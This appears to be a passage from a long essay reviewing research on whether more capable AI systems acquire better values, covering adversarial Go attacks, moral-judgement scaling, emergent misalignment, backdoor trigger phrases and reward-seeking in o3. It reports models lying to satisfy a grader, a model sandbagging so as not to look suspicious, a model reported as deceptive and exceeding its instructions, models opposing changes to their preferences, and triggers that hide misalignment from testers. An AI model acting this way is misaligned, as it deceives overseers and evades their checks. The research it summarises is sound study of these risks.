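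Whether the gaps in an AI system's abilities are closing depends on whether we compare the system with people or compare its abilities with each other. Suppose people score 100 on each of two tasks, and a system improves from 50 and 20 to 1,000 and 90. Its worst shortfall has shrunk from 80 points to 10, so it is much closer to matching people on both tasks. But its higher score has gone from 2.5 times its lower score to about 11 times, so its abilities have become more uneven.

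AI systems seem to be improving at some of their weakest abilities, but not all of them. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities and GPT-5 on only one, yet GPT-5 made no progress on storing memories, retrieving knowledge or speed. The scale also stops at 100%, so a model with full marks in maths could learn to solve problems that had defeated every mathematician without its score rising. An AI could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in a similarly uneven way, passing the human level at its weakest task long after it had far surpassed us at its strongest.

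### Odd mistakes and the Go programs

Slightly altered pictures can fool image-recognition programs. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to critics' conclusion that the programs understand nothing about what they classify. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and we don't take these as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

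They are right that one bizarre mistake proves little about a system's overall ability. A mistake matters more if an opponent can cause it at will, and this happened to the best Go programs. By 2022, KataGo played Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacker was so bad at Go in general that amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

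KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three kinds of program in most games, usually with some variation on the ring.

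After years of superhuman play, Go programs still had a weakness that a beginner could understand once somebody pointed it out. Such a weakness should have been easy to fix in Go, where the rules never change and programs can play as many practice games as needed. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that great ability and strange errors can coexist. It doesn't show that today's general systems have a weakness this simple, and a person hoping to defeat a superintelligence would have to find its weakness without thousands of practice games.

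### Do capable models think alike, and like us?

AI systems' mistakes suggest that they work differently inside from humans, but don't reveal how. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) objects to calling language models an "alien intelligence" until somebody defines the term in a way that lets researchers compare systems' inner workings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that "alien" can refer to several properties, such as organising thought around distinctions that humans can't make.

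Researchers can partly test this by checking which things a network treats as similar. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. To compare two networks, researchers can find a picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the ten pictures with the most similar representations. If three of the ten are the same in both networks, the overlap for that picture is 0.3.

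In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind to compare vision models given pictures with language models given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models are all approaching the same representation of the world, and named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. But the highest match they found was only about 0.16 out of 1.

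Later work supports a weaker version of the claim that models' representations converge. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matching examples, which would be very hard if the two had little structure in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although the same things were still close neighbours in different models.

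Models could become more like one another without becoming more like us. Reading provides a good test, because people slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{the words before it})$$

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model. A word the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one it gives a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model reads as people do, its surprisal should be high where they slow down. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting people's reading times. The match between surprisal and reading times was best after about two billion word pieces of training and then declined.

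Later work by Oh, Schuler and Shisen Yue traced much of the problem to rare words. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict even obscure names well, while an ordinary reader still pauses at them. So the mismatch comes at least partly from the models' greater knowledge, and doesn't necessarily mean that they process text in a strange way. In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues found further support for this. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier studies had used only the predictions from the last one. Predictions from the middle layers of large models matched human reading at least as well as those of small models.

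The evidence from vision is similarly mixed. Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image-recognition networks in 2022 and found that the most accurate ones relied less on the parts of a picture that people use. But training networks to rely on those parts made them both more accurate and more human-like, so accuracy doesn't require using different parts of a picture than people do. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported that as vision models got larger, they kept classifying objects more like people do, but their match with activity in the visual areas of primate brains stopped improving.

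In 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues found that larger models matched human brain activity better. Models trained on the kind of photographs people take also matched it better than models trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from learning about the same surroundings as we do. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from data that no human has looked at, might resemble the brain much less.

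## What values AI systems acquire, and whether they improve with capability

Larger models could come to represent the world much as we do without caring about anything we care about. If high capability tended to bring good values, stronger models should have better values than weaker ones, and it should be hard to give a strong model bad values. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

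The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. It has collected 40 million decisions from around the world. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on similar dilemmas. The dilemmas varied in nine ways, such as the characters' ages, their number and whether they were crossing the road legally.

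Takemoto worked out how much each factor affected a model's choices, then measured the model's distance from the average human:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here *m*ᵢ is how much factor *i* changes the model's chance of sparing someone, and *h*ᵢ is the same figure for humans. Suppose people are 50 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old and 30 points more likely to spare the larger group. If a model's figures are 80 and 70 points, and it matches people on everything else, its distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

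Larger models were closer to people. If *S* is the number of adjustable numbers in a model, the trend was

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model 2^10 = 1,024 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, by about 30% for a model with a billion adjustable numbers but only 9% for one with 100 billion.

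Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) earlier studied 52 models and also found that larger open models were closer to people. But newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. In the 2026 study too, a model's release date made no clear difference after Takemoto controlled for its size, although nearly all the models were released within the same two years.

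These results don't show that larger models are more moral. Takemoto points out that the human answers came mostly from Western countries and don't represent a universal standard. People in the original experiment also tended to spare executives rather than homeless people, so a model that valued everyone equally would seem further from human morality. More importantly, larger models are better at predicting what people write, and a model that predicted people's answers perfectly but cared about nobody could have a distance of zero from the human answers.

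### Preferences that fit together

A model might agree with people on many separate questions without having settled preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether each model's preferences were consistent with one another. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, drawn from a set of 500 possible events that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

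One sign of incoherence is a cycle of preferences, as in Taylor's example of tea, coffee and juice. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest. The preferences of more capable models also fitted a single utility function better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

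This supports Taylor's argument that very intelligent agents will tend to have consistent preferences. It doesn't show which preferences they will have, but Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar ones. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A moral realist might hope that the models are instead discovering the same moral truths, but some of the preferences make Mazeika and colleagues' explanation more likely. For example, GPT-4o seemed willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

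More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts. The models only stated these preferences in answers to questions and weren't actually resisting anyone.

The figure of ten lives to one is less solid than it sounds. To get it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value that a model puts on *N* lives in each country *X*:

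$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If *a* is the same for two countries, one life in the second is worth exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*) lives in the first. For example, if *b* is 0.23 higher in the second country, one life there is worth 1.26 lives in the first when *a* is 1, and 10 when *a* is 0.1. A slight preference for one country will therefore look like an enormous prejudice if the model's choices depend little on how many people are involved. The models also had to choose one of the two options, so they couldn't reply that all lives are equally valuable.

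A more general criticism is that models' answers depend on how researchers ask. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of attempts to give models psychological tests, describes studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Models gave many answers that looked principled, but did considerably worse when researchers changed the wording or the language. They may have been copying the form of a good answer without following the principle behind it.

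Mazeika and colleagues partly allowed for the effect of option order by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option then appears indifferent between the two. Some of the growth in coherence could therefore come from larger models being less affected by the order of the options. That would make their answers more consistent, but it would be a less dramatic change than the emergence of a value system.

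### Steady goals or scattered mistakes

If capable models had coherent goals that differed from their developers', their errors should all point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model has high variance if it picks different wrong answers each time, and high bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, as we would expect if it were pursuing a wrong goal.

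Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and a family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. For example, when they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Within the family of open models, larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions but seemed to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

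Their measure doesn't quite support this conclusion. Suppose that a model passes a particular programming test in a share *p* of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error is

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

so the incoherence on that test is simply *p*. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.9. A model that can't do the task therefore looks just as steady as one that is sabotaging it on purpose. This doesn't explain everything they found, because longer attempts at the same question were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

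Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected. They note that averaging is often impossible in the real world, where actions can't be undone. But AI systems have since produced long, correct proofs of famous theorems, so they can evidently catch many of their own mistakes in at least some fields.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think training had rewarded the wrong things in any way that mattered for those tasks. They accept that if training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are good evidence that the tested models didn't pursue a hidden goal in everything they did, but weaker evidence about models that have learned goals their developers didn't intend.

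### Safety training and missing models

Most of the models in these comparisons had been trained to be helpful and inoffensive. Takemoto favoured versions with this training because the others often gave unusable answers. Companies usually put more effort into training their strongest models, so any correlation between capability and values is hard to interpret.

Suppose that each extra unit of capability changes a model's behaviour by *b*, each unit of safety training improves it by *g*, and companies add *d* units of safety training for each unit of capability. A researcher who compares finished models will measure

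$$b + g\,d$$

If *b* is −1, *g* is 2 and *d* is 1, the result is +1. More capable models would then behave better even though capability itself was making them worse. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, for instance if a company rushed its strongest models to market with less safety training.

Companies also decide which models outsiders get to see. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model as highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what people had asked for without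 checking back.

This example shows that a more capable model can behave worse even when a company is trying to make it behave well. But it is only one model, which OpenAI had developed for only part of a year, so we can't conclude from it that capability makes values worse. If companies hold back strong models that behave badly, the trend among released models will also make capability and good behaviour look more closely linked than they are.

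Stronger models also look good on tests because they are more likely to recognise that they are being tested. The clearest evidence should therefore come from experiments that change a model's motives, or from models that have had no safety training.

### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples referred to ethics, politics or AI.

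Betley and colleagues then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, though the rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers on the eight questions. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

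Their controls helped to show what caused it:

| Training examples | Effect on ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Many malicious answers |
| Secure code for the same kinds of request | Almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it to teach a security class | Almost none |
| Helpful replies to harmful requests | Few, though the model became much readier to help with harmful requests |

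The class examples are the most revealing because the code was the same, and the result depended on whether writing it amounted to betraying the user. The model trained on insecure code also still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't just lost its safety training.

In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave malicious answers when the phrase was present but seemed normal otherwise, so anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have thought it was safe.

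OpenAI researchers later examined models with this problem using a method that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature was much more active in the misaligned models. In the original model's training text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also largely removed the misalignment.

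The misaligned models in these experiments were still fluent and knowledgeable, so they did not need good values to reach that level of ability, as we would expect if weak orthogonality is true. But GPT-4o was far from superintelligent, and a model that gives a malicious answer a fifth of the time may not have a stable goal.

The experiments also suggest that a language model's motives are linked, so that changing one tends to change others. When Betley and colleagues tried to change one habit, the model's whole character changed. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later trained a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally otherwise, but only by penalising it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a broadly malicious model, which was also more stable than the narrow one.

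It is possible to give a model one bad habit without changing the rest of its character, but by default other traits change too. A developer who tried to give a language model a love of paperclips might also give it other motives. This is a difficulty for strong orthogonality, at least when people build agents by adjusting a network that has already learned about people. It isn't necessarily reassuring, because the other motives can be bad as well as good.

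### Choosing a character

In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed the persona selection model as a general explanation for results like these. On this account, a language model learns to imitate many different characters while learning to predict human text. Later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

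To see how this could produce emergent misalignment, suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the assistant being honest, and is then given examples in which the assistant hides a security flaw from the user.

| Character | Chance at the start | How often it would do this | Chance after one example | Chance after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0.1% | 3% | almost 0 |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 65% | 9% |
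| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 32% | 91% |

The malicious character was very unlikely at first, but it explains the examples best. If users ask for the flaws so they can teach a class, all three characters would help, so the examples don't make any of them more likely. The real models remained much more mixed than this, but the calculation explains why the class examples did no harm.

On this account, an AI system's default character is roughly human because it comes from human writing. It would have several motives that limit one another, as most people in books and on the internet do. This is close to Amodei's view. The malicious answers fit it well, because a person who wanted to sound evil might give them and we would not expect them from a mind with alien goals.

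Models seem able to acquire a very wide range of characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model rate its own answers and used the ratings as its reward. Each of the 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions. One resulting model expressed love for the universe, another spoke as a loyal Party member, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. The original model always denied having feelings, but many of the trained models claimed to have them. Most of the trained models were fairly consistent from one question to the next.

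The counting argument would predict such varied results. But each model was choosing its own rewards, so small early differences could grow. Zhong also describes the work as mostly a toy project. Ordinary training, in which developers choose the rewards, should depend much less on chance.

### Learning to please the grader

Emergent misalignment came from examples written to be bad, but Byrnes expects training on results to make models ruthless even when nobody intends it. The best test of this prediction would use a capable model that had undergone extensive reinforcement learning but no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied such a model, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model saved at different points during its reinforcement learning.

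The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or to get a high score from its grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work during training. Both aims normally lead to the same behaviour, just as a student who loves history and one who only wants good marks may write the same essay. Watching the model therefore doesn't usually show which aim it has.

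Højmark and colleagues separated the two aims by changing what the model believed:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbed the claims as facts.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
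4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If *R* is how often a copy does something, the influence of the grader is

$$R(\text{grader wants it, other doesn't}) - R(\text{other wants it, grader doesn't})$$

A model that follows the grader will have a positive score, and one that follows the other authority will have a negative one.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, while others believed the reverse.

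| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted finished work | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was often explicit about its reasons. In one case it recalled that the leaders would count any broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would probably only run tests on the code, and decided to lie.

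A second task, falsifying a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other authorities changed much less. So the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anyone's wishes.

The evidence is less clear than the promise-breaking figures suggest. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and some of the retrained copies often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. The results also apply mainly to coding, where models get the most practice at satisfying a grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning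 than o3, but it is unknown whether that explains the difference.

Still, this is some of the best evidence on what happens by default, because safety training can't account for it. As o3 became more capable between the early and late versions, its honesty came to depend more on what it expected to be rewarded. That partly supports Byrnes. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted it to, so it wasn't indifferent to honesty under all conditions. But a machine that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty is close to what he means by ruthless.

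### Why some traits spread

Reward-seeking may spread because it is useful in many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and others die out. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward.

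A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a model can succeed at each kind of task either by using a trick that works only there or by thinking about the grader, which works on all of them. At first the model uses the trick 10,000 times as often. Each success makes a strategy 1% more common, and training allows 2,000 successes for each strategy, spread evenly over *k* kinds of task. The trick for any one kind of task gets only 2,000/*k* of them. At the end,

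$$\frac{\text{thinking about the grader}}{\text{any one trick}} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.01^{\,2000\,(1 - 1/k)}$$

With one kind of task, the trick is still 10,000 times as common as thinking about the grader. With two kinds, thinking about the grader is twice as common as either trick, and with ten it is about 6,000 times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL* uses a different simple model and similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking take over, even if it is very rare at the start.

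When a model learns the wrong goal, the usual remedy is to train it in more varied environments. This worked for the game-playing program that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. But a model that seeks reward does well in any new environment where it can tell what the grader will reward, so adding more environments may strengthen its reward-seeking.

The same reasoning gives developers some hope, since a good trait that earns rewards everywhere should also spread. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, this improved the models' scores on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results in a small open model, which also became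 harder to push into a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because the training examples weren't good enough or because those models had less room to improve.

So good traits can come in bundles too. But someone has to score the answers for truthfulness, and a model could learn to give answers the scorer likes instead of becoming truthful. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in which models learned shortcuts of this kind, such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases the problem didn't show up in the models' ordinary scores, which stayed the same or even improved.

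### Whether the character is only a surface

Anthropic has begun to include psychological assessments in its system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. For the card on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, a psychiatrist talked with the model for about 20 hours. The psychiatrist described a relatively healthy personality with some worries about being alone, its identity and having to perform well to earn its worth, which sounds much more like a conscientious employee than a paperclip maximizer.

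A psychiatrist's methods, though, rely on experience with patients who have human brains. A language model is trained on many accounts of therapy, so it can respond as a thoughtful patient would, whatever is going on inside it, just as an actor can play a generous person without being generous.

The persona selection model leaves open whether the network has goals apart from those of the character it produces. The network might have none, or it might use the character to achieve goals of its own. There are many possibilities between these two. For instance, the character could be sincere in conversation but have little influence over how the model works through a long programming task.

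One experiment provides some evidence of this last kind of split. A model that learned to cheat on real coding exercises went on to attempt sabotage, among other things. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

Models can also consider how they will be graded without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of thinking about grading in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. After improperly obtaining the correct answers to a task, a Claude Mythos model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This behavior doesn't make the model alien, since people do the same, but it does make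 a pleasant manner in conversation poor evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

Changing a model's beliefs is a better test than interviewing it, because the result doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. Højmark and colleagues also used this technique on two finished assistants, to test whether they would follow the grader or someone else on a minor point of coding style. When the grader's preference changed, the choices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved towards it by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 2 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. After both models had learned to cheat for rewards, the figures rose to 86 and 15. gpt-oss-120b was much more inclined to please the grader, though the two assistants may seem equally agreeable to a user.

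## What the public, philosophers and AI researchers believe

Someone who finds an AI assistant pleasant still has to guess how it would behave in situations where they have never seen it act. Many people seem to use its intelligence as a clue.

### Judging a machine's morals by its intelligence

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe nine experiments with 3,895 people in total. They pre-registered all nine, putting their plans on record in advance. The participants, who were mainly British, read about an agent and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be. The agent was sometimes an AI, such as the fictional OmegaAI, and sometimes a man called Tom.

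Some of the experiments compared separate groups. For example, one group read that experts had found OmegaAI extremely intelligent, and another read that they had found it very unintelligent. Other experiments asked the same people to rate an agent twice, for example first when its intelligence was very low, and again after reading that a breakthrough (in Tom's case, a pill) had made it superhuman. Each design makes up for a weakness in the other. People who answer the same questions twice may feel they ought to change their answers, while people who read only about a brilliant machine may imagine that an unusually careful company built it.

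In the last three experiments, Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also distinguished moral competence from moral motivation. Competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and being able to justify a judgement. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could have a great deal of moral competence without any moral motivation.

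Participants expected more of both from a more intelligent agent. When Myers and Everett compared separate groups, the agent's described intelligence accounted for 50% of the variance in ratings of competence and 16% in ratings of motivation, after they allowed for whether the agent was human. If the groups are the same size, a share η² corresponds to a gap between them of about

$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}$$

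standard deviations, which is 2.0 for competence and 0.9 for motivation. The effect on motivation is smaller, but psychologists would still call it large.

The before-and-after version of this experiment shows how differently people judged the machine and the man. These are the changes in their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the results imply:

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
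|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Extra intelligence raised the moral motivation people attributed to OmegaAI about twice as much as it did for Tom. It also made people trust OmegaAI far more, while hardly affecting their trust in Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people think of morality as natural in humans but as something a machine would have to work out. Another possible explanation is that OmegaAI simply had more room to improve, since Tom started 1.8 points higher on trust and the two ended about equal.

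The final experiment fits the duller explanation better. Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change each trait. Participants expected moral motivation to rise almost equally for the AI (0.92 standard deviations) and the human (0.89), and moral competence to rise by 1.25 for both.

The same people expected the breakthrough to make the AI more trustworthy (0.78) and also more dangerous (0.46). Across the nine experiments, greater intelligence sometimes raised the AI's danger ratings, sometimes lowered them and sometimes made no clear difference. People may think a more intelligent AI would mean well but could do more damage if it didn't. In the final experiment, people who expected the AI's moral motivation to improve more also expected its trustworthiness to rise more and its danger to rise less. People who wrongly expect an AI to have good motives could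 therefore be less careful with it.

Perhaps people just assume that anything with one good quality has others, which psychologists call a halo effect. Myers and Everett reply that a halo effect would raise all ratings about equally, whereas intelligence affected ratings of competence more than ratings of motivation. This shows that a halo effect isn't the whole explanation, but it could still account for some of the effect on motivation.

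None of this shows that the participants reject weak orthogonality. They said what they expected of an agent they knew almost nothing else about, so their answers are about what is likely by default. Someone could expect a brilliant machine to be fairly kind and still think a brilliant, cruel one is possible. But the expectation that smarter agents are kinder looks too strong when applied to people, since personality questionnaires show almost no link between intelligence and agreeableness.

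The belief that more intelligent machines are more moral may be roughly right about today's products, but for the wrong reason. More capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead will keep trusting new models even if competition leads companies to cut back on that training. They may also see less need for the training, which would make the cuts more likely.

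### Philosophers on moral facts and motives

Philosophers' best-known argument for expecting a superintelligence to be good depends on both moral realism and moral internalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 41.0% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.3% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. Another 12% were undecided. On a separate question, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. About 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey.

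Specialists in metaethics gave similar answers. Dung quotes figures of 65% for realism and 41% for internalism, with 45% for externalism.

These percentages don't reveal how many people hold both views. Imagine 100 metaethicists, of whom 65 are realists and 41 are internalists. All of the following are possible:

| | Both | Realism only | Internalism only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 6 | 59 | 35 | 0 |
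| No link between the views | 27 | 38 | 14 | 21 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 41 | 24 | 0 | 35 |

If Dung is right that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, the true number is below 27. So although each view is popular, probably only a minority of metaethicists accept both.

Even the exact number would overstate support for the argument. The survey question was about internalism in general, so the figure includes people who hold only the weaker forms, which are too weak to support the argument. Someone who accepts the strongest form could still agree with Dung and reject the argument.

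Opinion has been moving away from internalism. In departments chosen for comparison with 2009, PhilPapers found that internalism's share fell from 34.9% to 29.6%, while externalism's rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These figures are lower because they include people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.) Even so, only 31% of those who answered a question about practical reason leaned towards a Humean view, compared with 39% for an Aristotelian one. Bostrom tried to make his thesis independent of Hume's theory, which seems wise given these results.

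### AI researchers on goals and power

Surveys of AI researchers have come closer to the subject, though they have mostly asked about related ideas rather than the orthogonality thesis itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. About 10% of those he emailed replied.

Only 21% said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence implies.

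Of those who responded to a different statement, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can know a great deal without wanting anything. Bostrom's claim is instead about which final goals an intelligent agent could have. If the respondent is right about superintelligence too, we would need to ask whether it would have goals at all before asking whether they would be good or bad.

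The low response rate matters more than the small sample. Suppose that people who expect AIs to develop such drives were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. If a share *p* of the replies agree, the share among everyone Field emailed is

$$\frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 51% and those people were twice as likely to reply (*k* = 2), the share is only 34%. If they were half as likely to reply, it is 68%. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

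He also suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism about AI risk. Of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group contained only about 23 people, so the gap could easily be chance. People more familiar with the idea also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

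Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced systems could be dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result suggests that the disagreement is about more than vocabulary.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey that asked about Russell's argument directly. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded, a response rate of about 15%. Russell worries that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. His argument assumes that great ability doesn't by itself correct a bad goal. Of those who saw a summary of the argument, 41% said it pointed to a very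 important problem and another 13% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The typical respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except taking actions to attain power. This can be consistent with Field's 51%, because Field asked about any sufficiently advanced AI and set no date. Someone could expect power-seeking eventually and still doubt that it will appear by 2043.

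When participants rated eleven possible harms, misinformation ranked first for extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The ranking doesn't show how likely participants thought each harm was, since a harm can deserve concern because it is probable or would be terrible.

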